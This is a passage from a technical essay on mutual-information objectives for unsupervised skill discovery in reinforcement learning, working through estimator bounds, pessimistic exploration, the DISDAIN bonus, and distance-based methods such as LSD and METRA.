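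The following calculation follows from the Barber–Agakov bound and Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the skill is a string of 100 random bits, with an entropy of 69.31 nats, and the agent sets 100 switches to match it.

1. The program finishes training the policy and the discriminator, then freezes both. It runs 10,000 new, independent episodes, each with a freshly drawn skill.
2. It mixes the discriminator with 1% uniform guessing, so q′(z|s) = 0.99 q(z|s) + 0.01 × 2^−100. The probabilities still sum to one, so the average reward still can't exceed the mutual information.
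3. The reward in each episode is ln q′(z|s) − ln p(z). It's at most 69.30 nats, when the original discriminator is certain of the right skill. It's at least ln 0.01, or −4.61 nats, when the original discriminator gives that skill no probability. The range is 73.91 nats.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average exceeds the true average by more than 73.91 × √(ln 100 / 20,000), or 1.12 nats, with probability at most 1%.
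5. If the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty in all 10,000 episodes, the sample average is 69.30 nats. Subtracting the margin certifies 68.2 nats.

The distribution-free cap for the same number of samples is 23.4 nats. The mixing in step 2 is essential because it gives the reward the finite range that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Even if the discriminator put all its probability on the wrong skill in one episode out of ten, the program could still certify 60.8 nats.

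For a smaller set of 64 skills, the same method certifies 4.02 of the 4.16 nats if identification is perfect over 10,000 episodes. In the two-cell world, a fixed discriminator with the exact probabilities needs about 1,100 episodes for a margin of 0.1 nats. The general formula requires 145,000, but it gives an upper limit as well as a lower one.

This is consistent with the theorem, whose proof relies on decoys that replace a huge range of values with a shorter list. A known prior excludes those decoys, so the certificate is only as reliable as the program's random draws. If a programmer restarts the random-number generator from a 32-bit seed before each episode, the program can produce only about 4.3 billion of the 2^100 skills, and the mutual information is at most 22.2 nats. The calculation would still give 68.2 nats, and there is only about a 1.2% chance that a seed would repeat within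 10,000 episodes and reveal the mistake.

*GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) applied the same kind of bound to image generators. Each generator turned 64 random numbers, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, into a picture of a face. Alemi and Fischer trained a separate network to give a normalised probability distribution over the original numbers, then evaluated it on newly generated pictures. For three generators the bounds were 41, 70 and 104 nats. A distribution-free certificate of 104 nats would need about 3 × 10^21 pictures.

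Alemi and Fischer don't give a formal confidence level, but their results varied by less than 2% across 128 training runs for each generator. The bounds were quite loose, since a slower method that fitted each picture separately raised them to 87, 111 and 155 nats.

A formal certificate for continuous skills also requires an upper limit on the reward. Mixing in 1% of the prior still keeps the reward above ln 0.01, but a probability density can be arbitrarily high, so the reward can be too. The program can clip the reward at a maximum chosen in advance, which can only lower the average, so the result remains a lower bound.

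All these certificates depend on a good discriminator, but adding a contrastive comparison can help when the discriminator is mediocre. Brekelmans and colleagues describe a bound called GIWAE that does this. It draws the K − 1 alternatives from the discriminator's predictions instead of the prior, and a critic picks out the true skill. The bound is the discriminator's average reward plus a contrastive term of at most log K. The number of candidates therefore must grow exponentially with the discriminator's KL gap rather than with the whole mutual information. If the discriminator already accounts for 66 of 69 nats, the contrastive term needs to supply only the remaining 3.

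Also knowing p(s|z), the probability of each output given its input, makes it possible to measure much larger values. For an image generator with 100 random inputs, Brekelmans and colleagues placed the mutual information between about 480 and 488 nats. A contrastive lower bound that used the same knowledge and a million samples reached only 13.8 nats. Agents can rarely use this approach, because it requires a formula for the probability of each state under each skill.

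### Where the limit binds

The exception for a known prior extends beyond skills. In empowerment, the program can calculate how likely its policy was to choose each action, so it can certify the information between actions and later states with a normalised network that predicts the actions. The exception also applies to a skill prior that changes during training, provided the program uses the current probabilities to calculate the reward and keeps them fixed during the test.

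The limit does apply when the program has to learn both marginals from data, as is usual for the mutual information between two states, two parts of a state, or the earlier and later parts of a trajectory. A normalised network that predicts one state from the other can still give an upper bound on the conditional entropy. But a lower bound on the mutual information also requires a lower bound on the entropy of the predicted state, which McAllester and Stratos show is hard to certify.

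Unknown marginals matter only if the mutual information is large. For the gripper and object positions in MUSIC, the estimate was 0.164 nats. In DADS, the mutual information between the skill and the next state can't exceed the entropy of the skill, so a small set of skills keeps the mutual information small even though the program has to approximate the distribution of next states.

Camera images are a harder case because, as Ozair and colleagues note, the mutual information between successive frames grows with the number of objects in the scene. Suppose each object is equally likely to be in any of 50 places, independently of the others, and doesn't move between frames. Each object then adds ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Eight objects give 31.3 nats and nine give 35.2, while a million independent pairs of frames can certify at most 32.6. A million successive frames from a robot's camera would certify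 less, because they aren't independent samples.

Suppose one behaviour has 80 nats of mutual information between successive frames and another has 40. A distribution-free proof that the first has more would need a lower bound above 40 nats for it, which a million samples can't provide. An uncertified estimate may still rank the two correctly, but a designer could verify the ranking only by making assumptions about what the camera can see.

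## Why do these agents avoid unfamiliar states?

A program can verify how well an agent's skills can be told apart by freezing the policy and the discriminator and running new episodes. During training, however, both keep changing, and the discriminator learns only from states the agent has already visited. In other states its output is a guess, but the program still uses it to compute the agent's reward.

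Suppose there are 128 equally likely skills, and each state in the table is one that only a single skill reaches.

| State | Probability the discriminator gives the true skill | Reward (nats) | Exact log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and well recognised | 1 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| New, with a uniform guess | 1/128 | 0 | 4.85 |
| New, with a confident wrong guess | 0.001 | −2.06 | 4.85 |

The exact reward is the same in all three rows, because the state identifies the skill with certainty. The low reward for new states is therefore an artifact of the estimator. Strouse and colleagues named this problem pessimistic exploration in 2021. In their experiments they replaced negative rewards with zero, which would raise the reward in the last row from −2.06 to 0. The new state's reward would still be 4.85 nats lower than the familiar one's.

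The discriminator's guess about a new state would improve if the agent kept returning there. Suppose two skills share a familiar state, where the exact reward is log 64, or 4.16 nats. If one of them moved to a new state of its own, the exact reward would rise to 4.85 nats for both. But if the discriminator is a table of counts that starts with one imaginary visit from each skill, the reward in the new state is 0 at first, and the skill has to visit 126 times before it matches the reward in the shared state. The policy will probably learn to avoid the new state long before then. A reinforcement-learning update uses the current reward, so the agent gets no reward for collecting data that would make the discriminator more accurate later.

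### Overlapping skills and missing data

A discriminator's predictions may be uncertain because two skills lead to the same state. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which changing the policy can reduce but collecting more data can't. Predictions may also be uncertain because the discriminator has been trained on too few examples of a state. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more visits to the state would reduce it. Exact mutual information penalises only the overlap between skills, but the discriminator's reward also penalises the lack of data, through the KL gap in the Barber–Agakov bound.

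One network's output can't separate the two, since 50% for each of two skills could mean either. Strouse and colleagues therefore trained several discriminators from different random starting weights and paid the agent where they disagreed. They call the bonus DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward):

bonus = H(average of the discriminators' predictions) − average of H(each discriminator's prediction)

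The bonus is the entropy of the discriminators' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two discriminators both give skills A and B 50% each, these entropies are equal and the bonus is zero. If one gives A 90% and the other gives B 90%, their average prediction is still 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the bonus is 0.368 nats. The bonus measures how much the agent would learn about which discriminator is right if it found out which skill was running.

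The bonus works only if the discriminators disagree in new states. If they all made the same uniform guess there, the bonus would be zero and the agent would have no more reason to explore than without it. The discriminators disagree because they start with different weights.

### Four Rooms and the Atari games

Four Rooms is a grid of 104 states. Each episode starts in the top left corner and lasts 20 steps, which is long enough to reach every state but one. Strouse and colleagues gave the agent 128 skill labels and rewarded it only for the final state. Since the agent can reach at most 103 states, some labels have to share a destination, which limits the effective number of skills to about 98 when all labels are equally likely.

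Agents without a bonus never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room. Agents with DISDAIN explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, reaching about 90 in the best runs. Agents with more skills also did better when the program picked a target state and ran whichever skill the discriminator associated with it.

The bonus had to compete with a reward of up to 4.85 nats for familiar states. With two discriminators, disagreement can't exceed 0.693 nats, but Strouse and colleagues multiplied it by 10. To check whether averaging several discriminators alone explained the gain, they also trained agents with the same ensemble but no bonus. These did slightly better than agents with a single discriminator, but much worse than those with DISDAIN.

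The published learning curves average the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, so they show how each method performs when training goes well. Both DISDAIN and a simpler bonus slowed learning and made runs more variable. The simpler bonus gave a reward of 1/√n for ending in a state for the nth time, whatever the discriminators predicted, and it raised the number of skills about as much as DISDAIN did. The Four Rooms results therefore show that agents need an incentive to visit new states, but they don't show that rewarding disagreement between discriminators works better than rewarding novelty.

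The two kinds of bonus gave different results on 57 Atari video games, where the agent saw only the screen. There are too many possible screens to count visits to each, so Strouse and colleagues used random network distillation (RND) as the novelty bonus. RND trains one network to copy the output of another whose random weights stay fixed, and uses the copying error as the bonus, because the error is larger for unfamiliar images. The agents had 64 skill labels, and each method had three runs per game.

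| Method | Games with more skills than without a bonus | Games with over 5 more skills | Games with over 10 more skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Ensemble without the bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |

RND helped in about half the games, which is what we would expect from chance alone. When Strouse and colleagues increased the RND bonus until it was about as large as the skill reward, the agents learned fewer skills. They suggest that RND suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas a skill reward changes throughout training. RND also rewards the agent for reaching any unfamiliar image, whether or not the discriminator needs more examples of it.

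Most of DISDAIN's gains on Atari were modest, and it added more than five skills in fewer than a third of the games. Strouse and colleagues also counted the distinct positions the player's character visited per episode in six games. DISDAIN clearly increased this count in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but all the methods had similar counts in the other four games. An agent can evidently learn more distinguishable skills without visiting more positions.

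### Does the bonus change the objective?

As long as the bonus lasts, the agent maximises something other than mutual information. The bonus should disappear as the discriminators are trained on more data and their predictions converge, leaving only the original skill reward. In the Atari runs, the bonus was usually larger than the skill reward early in training and shrank as the skills stabilised. Overlapping skills earn no lasting bonus, because well-trained discriminators all predict the same overlap.

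The bonus has to fade almost completely, however. On Atari, Strouse and colleagues multiplied the disagreement by 180, so a remaining disagreement of 0.01 nats would still add 1.8 nats to the reward, compared with 4.16 for a perfectly recognised skill. In their tests, discriminators with hidden layers never came to agree, so they used 40 linear ones, all taking the same learned features of the screen as input. This made agreement easier to reach, but discriminators that share features and training data can also agree on a wrong answer, and then the bonus vanishes too early. DISDAIN still helped when the weight on disagreement or the number of discriminators varied more than tenfold.

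### Exploring first and learning skills afterwards

A year earlier, Campos and colleagues had traced poor exploration to the same cause and proposed a different remedy. They calculated that with N skills the reward can reach log N in a familiar state but is zero in a state that no skill has visited. If the discriminator has an extra class for "none of these skills", the reward for an unvisited state falls towards negative infinity. They also found that the reward for an unvisited state is zero in methods that predict the state from the skill, such as DADS, because the state has the same vanishing probability under every skill.

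Although the calculation assumes perfect estimates, it does not show that the mutual information itself discourages exploration. The exact p(z|s) is undefined in states that no skill ever visits, and the reward of zero comes from assuming it is uniform there. Once a single skill reaches such a state, however rarely, the exact p(z|s) is one for that skill and the exact reward is log N.

Trained discriminators don't always assign equal probability to every skill in unfamiliar states. Campos and colleagues trained agents with ten skills in a two-dimensional maze and plotted the discriminator's output over the whole maze. The discriminator had divided the visited area into one region per skill and extended those regions into places the agent had never been. The agent could therefore have followed its skills into much of the unexplored maze without losing any reward.

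The objective may be partly responsible for the agents staying near the start. An agent with ten skills can earn at most log 10, or 2.30 nats, and ten distinguishable places fit easily into the first room. Once the skills are distinct, the agent has no reason to leave, even if mutual information is computed exactly. Four Rooms is a better test of pessimism because the first room holds only about a quarter of the states, and an agent with 128 skills has to leave it to approach the maximum.

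Campos and colleagues proposed a remedy called Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), which assigns a fixed set of states to the skills before the policy starts learning. In 2020, they compared it with simplified versions of DIAYN and DADS in several mazes.

In a small square maze, neither of the older methods reached the right-hand side. EDL's skills spread over the whole maze, even when EDL relied on an exploration policy trained to visit states evenly to find those states. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left end completely changed the skills the older methods learned but changed EDL's skills little.

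In the hardest maze, which had narrow passages between its rooms, the older methods got no further than a policy with random weights. EDL's exploration policy also failed to get through the passages, so Campos and colleagues supplied EDL with states from all over the maze. EDL then covered the maze, but they needed a further technique to stop the policy from getting stuck on its way to the assigned states.

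### Newer tests, and skills from a continuous range

The maze result has held up in more recent work. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, trained DIAYN and DADS with ten skills for 250,000 steps. Both learned clearly separate paths, but neither reached the far corner. Their own method estimates how often each skill visits each state and adds a bonus for states new to the skill being run. With no bonus, or with a bonus weight of 0.02, it also left part of the maze unexplored. A weight of 0.04 gave wide and distinct skills, while at 0.08 the ends of the paths scattered and the skills became unstable. Unlike DISDAIN's, this bonus depends on how familiar a state is to one skill, not on whether a discriminator can recognise the skill there.

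Xiao and colleagues also tested larger environments by training simulated robots without a task and then giving them 100,000 steps to learn one. On four reaching tasks with a robot arm, agents that had started with DIAYN scored between 12 and 21, while the underlying learning algorithm on its own scored between 72 and 117. On all four tasks with a four-legged robot, the DIAYN agents scored about twice as high as the algorithm on its own. These scores measure how useful the early training was, so we can't tell from them whether the arm did badly because it had avoided new positions.

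*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) reports mixed evidence. They trained DIAYN in four grid environments, first on the skill reward and then on a task. Maps of the agent's visits showed that it favoured corners and other easily recognised areas, and coverage was poor when the agent saw images. But when it saw a simple encoding of the grid, DIAYN had the highest coverage of any method in three of the four environments by the end of training.

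Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the distinctive objects in those three environments, which make states easier to recognise. The layouts also changed between episodes, which could spread out the agent's positions even if its behaviour stayed the same. In the fourth environment, an empty room with a fixed start, DIAYN did not cover the possible observations well.

A wrong guess can reduce the reward far more when skills are continuous. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) explains that the discriminator then predicts the parameters of a distribution over skills, such as the centre and width of a bell curve. Suppose the skill is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. An exactly correct prediction gives a reward of 2.08 nats. If the network is just as confident in a new state but misses by 0.5, the reward is −10.42 nats. With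 128 labels, the discriminator would have to give the true skill a probability of about one in four million for the reward to be that low.

DISDAIN is also harder to compute for continuous skills, because there may be no formula for the entropy of several averaged curves. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by measuring how much several networks disagree about a single number, the reward a policy will collect. Its agent learns a continuous family of policies, one for each possible task, and explores with a policy for which the predictions vary most. In simulated control tasks, it needed considerably less data than agents with other exploration methods. This supports using disagreement to guide exploration with continuous policies, but the agent's reward wasn't a mutual information, so it had no pessimistic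 skill discriminator to correct.

Even a perfect discriminator would not always lead an agent to informative states. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses DIAYN's exact objective, including its reward for random actions, in an environment with five states. Only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. The paper proves that an agent using any set of skills that is optimal in the worst case learns this fact at most half the time.

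## Why do these agents settle for tiny differences?

Agents rewarded for I(Z;S) often learn to hold slightly different poses in environments where they could have learned to run. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN and DADS on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with skills from a continuous range. Under both methods, the robot learned to hold various postures near its starting point. They also found that, on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average distance between the first and last states of an episode was smaller for trained DIAYN and DADS agents than for a policy that acted at random.

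More training could make the skills less useful. In a hurdle test, a second program chose among eight frozen skills and earned a reward for each hurdle HalfCheetah cleared. The program did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills trained for 2 million episodes than with those trained for 500,000.

Two years earlier, Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues had found a related problem in VIC (*Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, 2020). They trained 16 skills on camera images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and ran each skill for 90 steps. Each skill moved the arm to its own end position, wherever the arm had started. These positions covered only part of the arm's range, and the arm rarely opened, because 16 folded positions were easy enough to tell apart.

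### The entropy ceiling

When the set of skills is finite, even the exact mutual information stops rising once every state identifies its skill, as in the maze with ten skills, so the estimator isn't the cause. The maximum is the entropy of the skill prior, which is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for the 16 Reacher skills.

Suppose skill A holds a joint at position +d and skill B holds it at −d, while the sensor adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. For a reading s, the exact probability of skill A is 1/(1 + exp(−2ds/σ²)). The mutual information is therefore

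I(Z;S) = ln 2 − E[ln(1 + exp(−2ds/σ²))]

where the average is over readings under skill A. (Skill B gives the same value by symmetry.)

| Position d | Mutual information (nats) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.111 | 16% |
| σ | 0.337 | 49% |
| 2σ | 0.633 | 91% |
| 3σ | 0.689 | 99.4% |
| 4σ | 0.693 | 99.99% |

If the noise is 0.1 degrees, two poses only 0.6 degrees apart give 99.4% of the maximum mutual information. Sending the two skills to opposite ends of a building could add at most 0.004 nats. A trained discriminator often needs a larger gap to tell the skills apart, because a smooth network can't switch its prediction over a tiny distance until training has made the transition steep enough, and this error in the discriminator pushes the poses further apart.

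Small differences are enough to reach the ceiling on mutual information, but large ones would reach it too, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain why agents settle for small ones. Park and colleagues argue that, among the many behaviours with the same mutual information, the agent settles on whichever is easiest to learn. Bending a joint takes a few steps, while walking requires coordinated movements of all the legs.

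They also argue that static behaviour is more predictable, and the table shows how exact mutual information can favour it. Poses at 3σ give 0.689 nats. If the robot instead walked three metres in either direction, but stumbled so much that its final position had a standard deviation of three metres, the result would be only 0.337 nats. This may explain why the trained agents moved less than random ones.

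*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also describes mutual information mainly as a way to assign behaviours to skill labels, and argues that something else has to determine which behaviours the agent learns.

### Making skills depend on the starting point

Baumli and colleagues tried to make VIC's skills more useful by changing which differences the agent was rewarded for. VIC's discriminator predicts the skill from the first and last states of an episode, s₀ and s_T. If the last state already identifies the skill, H(Z|s_T) is zero. H(Z|s₀,s_T) lies between zero and H(Z|s_T), so it is also zero, and the first state adds no information about the skill. The agent can therefore earn the full reward by assigning a fixed destination to each skill.

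Relative VIC trains a second discriminator that sees only the last state. The reward is

q(z|s₀,s_T) − q_abs(z|s_T)

which is high when the change from start to finish identifies the skill but the destination alone doesn't. With logarithms and accurate networks, the average would be I(s₀;Z|s_T), the information that the starting state adds once the destination is known. Baumli and colleagues found that plain probabilities worked well in practice. They acknowledge that the result, like the DADS reward, isn't a true lower bound.

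With this reward, each Reacher skill rotated the joints by a certain amount from wherever the arm started, and the skills covered more of the arm's range. In the game Seaquest, each of VIC's skills moved the character toward one spot on the screen, whereas each new skill moved it in a consistent direction. Baumli and colleagues then let a controller choose between these skills and ordinary actions in six Atari games. The results were mixed, but in most of the games the controller learned faster with the new skills than with VIC's.

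This reward doesn't require large movements either. Suppose a joint starts at a random angle on a circle, and 16 skills turn it by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 degrees. The skill can't be inferred from the final angle alone, but the starting and final angles together identify it exactly. The average reward is then 1 − 1/16, the highest possible with 16 skills. The size of the maximum reward therefore can't explain the wider coverage on Reacher, which perhaps arose because larger rotations were easier for the network to detect in the images.

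### Infinite mutual information in a deterministic simulator

When skills come from a continuous range, the estimator can cause agents to settle for tiny differences. Suppose the skill z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and skill z moves a robot z millimetres. Every episode starts in the same state, and neither the policy nor the simulator adds any randomness. Divide the range of skills into n equal bins. The final position identifies the bin, so the mutual information is at least ln n. This holds for every n, so the mutual information is infinite.

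*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves more generally, by the same method, that two continuous variables have infinite mutual information if one is a continuous function of the other, even over only part of their range. The size of the movement makes no difference, so the mutual information is also infinite for a robot that moves z kilometres.

Mutual information can be infinite even when some skills behave identically. If skills z and 1 − z always end in the same place, the position still narrows an infinite range of skills down to two, so the mutual information remains infinite. Alemi and Fischer state that the mapping must be invertible, which is too strict, but they are right that some deterministic mappings give a finite value. If the robot records only whether a number is positive or negative, the mutual information is at most one bit. But a policy that behaves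 the same way for 99% of its skills and uses the rest to vary its position by up to a millimetre still has infinite mutual information.

All these policies therefore have the same exact mutual information. In real experiments the value is finite, because agents act partly at random during training and computers round numbers. Alemi and Fischer calculate that storing a number between −1 and 1 in the standard 32-bit format limits the mutual information to 26 bits, or 18.0 nats, per dimension. Rounding gives the agent little reason to move further, because this format keeps about as many significant digits for small numbers as for large ones. For example, dividing every position by 1,024 loses no information unless the numbers become extremely small.

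### How the estimator's resolution creates a preference

Researchers had already met this problem when trying to measure how much information a network's internal layers keep about its input. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains that the true value is infinite for many common network designs with continuous inputs, while estimates that sort values into bins are finite and depend on bin size. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that such estimates often describe geometry, as seen through the chosen estimator, rather than information.

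The same thing happens with an agent's skills. Suppose they are spread evenly along a line and the estimator sorts positions into bins one centimetre wide. The estimate is zero if all the skills fall within one bin, 4.61 nats if they cover a metre and 6.91 if they cover ten. Every tenfold increase in distance adds 2.30 nats, although the exact mutual information is infinite in every case.

This incentive fades as the InfoNCE estimate nears its ceiling of log K, where K is the number of candidates. With K = 256 and a critic that can resolve only these centimetre bins, the best estimate is 4.39 nats for one metre, 5.38 for ten and 5.53 for a hundred, so the last tenfold increase adds only 0.15 nats.

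A discriminator's assumptions can impose a much lower ceiling. For continuous skills, Park and colleagues analyse a common version of DIAYN in which the discriminator predicts a bell curve of fixed width one, centred on a guess μ(s). If the skills come from a standard bell curve in m dimensions, the average reward is

m/2 − ½ E‖z − μ(s)‖²

The maximum is m/2, or one nat for two-dimensional skills, and the agent reaches it when μ(s) equals z in every state. A network can achieve this even if the skills differ by only a millimetre, because it can multiply the small differences by a large number. The exact mutual information has no such limit, so it is the estimator that leaves the agent with no reward for greater precision.

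Noise in the environment is different because it affects the exact objective. If a robot moves a distance Lz in one dimension, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the noise has standard deviation σ, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + L²/σ²). This grows only logarithmically with distance, and reducing σ tenfold increases it exactly as much as increasing L tenfold.

### Why mutual information has no notion of distance

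A one-to-one transformation of the state leaves the mutual information unchanged, because an observer could undo it. In the formula, the transformation divides both densities in the ratio p(s|z)/p(s) by the same factor, which cancels. If one robot moves a thousand times as far as another, and its random errors are also a thousand times larger, the mutual information is the same for both. The table's values for ±d rise because the distance grows while the sensor noise stays fixed.

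Ozair and colleagues pointed out this property in 2019 and proposed an alternative, the Wasserstein dependency measure. Like mutual information, it compares the true joint distribution with the one the variables would have if they were unrelated:

I_W(Z;S) = W(p(z,s), p(z)p(s))

W is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by the distance it travels. Designers have to choose a metric, which is the way that distance is measured.

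In the example with skills at +d and −d, now without noise, the joint distribution puts half its probability on (A, +d) and half on (B, −d). The unrelated distribution puts a quarter on each of the four combinations. Turning the first into the second means moving a quarter of the probability from (A, +d) to (A, −d) and another quarter from (B, −d) to (B, +d), each over a distance of 2d. The work is ½ × 2d, or d. The mutual information is 0.693 nats for every positive d, while the Wasserstein measure doubles when d doubles.

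But the probability could also move from (A, +d) to (B, +d), which changes the label but not the position. If the two labels are a distance c apart in the metric, the measure is the smaller of d and c/2. The exact Wasserstein measure therefore also has an upper limit, c/2, set by the distance between skills.

To calculate the measure, Ozair and colleagues use an equivalent form:

I_W(Z;S) = max over f of E[f(z,s)] − E₀[f(z,s)]

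The critic f has to satisfy a Lipschitz constraint: its scores for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between them. This limit on its slope stops the critic from inflating its scores, as the normaliser does in MINE. Without this constraint, as Ozair and colleagues explain, the network could exaggerate one tiny difference until it needed no others.

The tested version kept InfoNCE's logarithm and added the Lipschitz constraint to its critic. Its estimate still levels off at log K, but only after the states have moved apart. With 256 candidates, a score gap of 5 gives an estimate of 4.55 nats, and that gap now requires states at least 5 units apart.

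### Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery

Park and colleagues arrived at a similar objective from a discriminator. Let φ be a network that turns a state into a vector with as many dimensions as the skill, and let Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) be the change over an episode. If the discriminator uses Δ as its guess, its average reward contains

−½ E‖z − Δ‖² = E[Δ·z] − ½ E‖Δ‖² + constant

The first term on the right rewards movement in the direction of z, and the second penalises the length of the movement. Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) drops the second term. Scaling up φ would then increase the reward without limit, so LSD also requires ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states. A large Δ therefore requires a large change in the agent's actual state. At each step the agent receives the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, and these rewards add up to Δ·z over the episode.

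The next table gives the best value of each objective for two-dimensional skills when skill z moves the agent by Lz, with no randomness.

| Distance L | Exact mutual information | Fixed-width discriminator (nats) | Same, with the Lipschitz constraint (nats) | LSD (units of distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | Infinite | 1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 | 1 | 2 |
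| 10 | Infinite | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The constraint alone gives the agent a reason to move only until its movement is as long as the skill vector. Consistent with this, when Park and colleagues added the constraint to DIAYN, Ant still didn't travel far. Removing any of LSD's components sharply reduced the area Ant covered.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, later showed that LSD's objective is a simplified Wasserstein measure that uses straight-line distance. This measure applies separate Lipschitz constraints to states and skills, which they acknowledge isn't equivalent to constraining the whole critic. Separate constraints remove the ceiling of c/2, because as φ(s) grows, the score can change faster with the skill, as if the labels were moving apart along with the states.

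LSD measures how far, on average, the agent moves in the direction assigned to its skill. Random variation around that average doesn't reduce the reward, so LSD and mutual information can rank the same two behaviours in opposite orders. Suppose an agent has two skills, coded as +1 and −1, and uses them to hold poses one centimetre either side of zero, with random variation of a millimetre. The mutual information is 0.693 nats and the LSD value is 0.01 metres. If the skills instead move the agent one metre in opposite directions on average, but with random variation of 100 metres, the mutual information falls to 0.00005 nats and the LSD value rises to 1 metre.

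The skill codes must also average to zero. With ordinary codes, such as (1,0) and (0,1), the agent could earn a reward by going to the same distant place under every skill, although the mutual information would be zero. Park and colleagues therefore shift the codes so that any movement common to all skills cancels out.

In the 2022 experiments, LSD's continuous skills took Ant far from the start in almost every direction. On Ant and a simulated humanoid, they covered more of the floor than every other method in the comparison, including versions of DIAYN and DADS restricted to the robot's position. With 16 discrete skills, Ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, two flips and three poses.

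The learned directions also remained useful outside the training area. In a test with a point moving on a plane, LSD and a position-only version of DIAYN both reached every goal within 10 units of the centre along each axis. When the goals were up to 80 units away, LSD reached 92% of them and DIAYN reached 15%.

### The metric decides what the agent learns

Expressing positions in millimetres instead of metres doesn't affect mutual information, but it makes position count a thousand times as much in a straight-line distance. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each part of the state by how much it varied under a random policy. This scaling is also a choice, since it gives extra weight to anything that random actions rarely change.

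On Ant, LSD's continuous skills mainly changed the robot's position on the floor, where it could make the largest displacement. The learned vector φ(s) had almost no correlation with the angles of the leg joints, which swing back and forth as the robot walks. Park and colleagues warned that LSD may fail with camera images, where distance between pixels often has little to do with movement. METRA instead measures distance by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists other distances, including ones based on how hard a change is to control or on descriptions in language.

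Rewarding distance can also produce too much movement. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* notes that the usual distance-based objective produces skills that move as fast as possible, which may be undesirable on a robot. An alternative that also controls the length of each movement was hard to train from scratch, because it gave the agent less incentive to match its direction to the skill.

Large movements aren't necessarily meaningful either. Rho and colleagues trained agents to play competitive games such as sumo and boxing, with a DIAYN-style reward to keep five or six skills distinct. A language model then described videos of the skills, and Rho and colleagues scored how much the descriptions differed. They compared their method with DIAYN, DADS and METRA, none of which had a game to indicate which differences were useful. Their method scored about twice as high as the best of these on Ant and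 a humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm.

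## What is rewarded when part of the bound is dropped?

METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) measures distance in time steps, whereas LSD used straight-line distance. Simulated robots trained with METRA learned to move around from camera images alone. Park and colleagues present it as an alternative to mutual information, but a later analysis argues that it is largely a mutual-information method whose reward leaves out the normaliser.

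### How METRA works

METRA trains a network φ that turns each state into a short vector with as many dimensions as the skill. Its measure of distance is temporal distance, the smallest number of steps in which the agent could get from one state to another. This number is the same whether the program records joint angles or pixels. For any two adjacent states, φ has to satisfy

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

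Two states that are n steps apart can therefore be at most n units apart in φ's space. Suppose a robot can swing a leg from one extreme to the other in 5 steps but needs 200 steps to cross the floor. The two leg positions can then be at most 5 units apart, while opposite sides of the floor can be up to 200 units apart. If φ has only two dimensions, the objective is highest when they encode the robot's position on the floor and leave out its legs.

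Training repeats four steps.

1. The program draws a skill z, runs the policy for an episode and stores the transitions.
2. It adjusts φ to increase the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z over stored transitions, with a penalty of weight λ on steps longer than one unit.
3. It raises λ if the steps are too long and lowers it if they are short enough.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z at every step.

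As in LSD, the rewards in an episode add up to the agent's net displacement in the direction of its skill.

In METRA, Park and colleagues replace mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure because mutual information ignores distance. To make the measure practical, they score a state and a skill by the dot product of a state vector, φ(s), and a skill vector, consider only the last state of the episode, and use the skill z itself as the skill vector. Because of the last simplification, the agent earns the most reward by moving in a straight line through φ's space, and they acknowledge that this may limit the variety of skills. METRA also treats distance as the same in both directions, so if a robot can fall over in 5 steps but needs 100 to get up, φ can place the two states at most 5 units apart.

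In 2023, Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments, with eight runs for most comparisons. METRA was the only method that learned from camera images to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around. The floors were coloured so that the robot could tell where it was. LSD learned to travel when given joint angles but not when given images. Methods that rewarded only exploration left much of the floor unvisited even on Ant, because a robot can always find new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

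The comparison shows that METRA works well in these environments. It can't show that the Wasserstein measure is the reason, because METRA differs from DIAYN and DADS in its critic, constraint and reward.

### The representation loss resembles a contrastive bound

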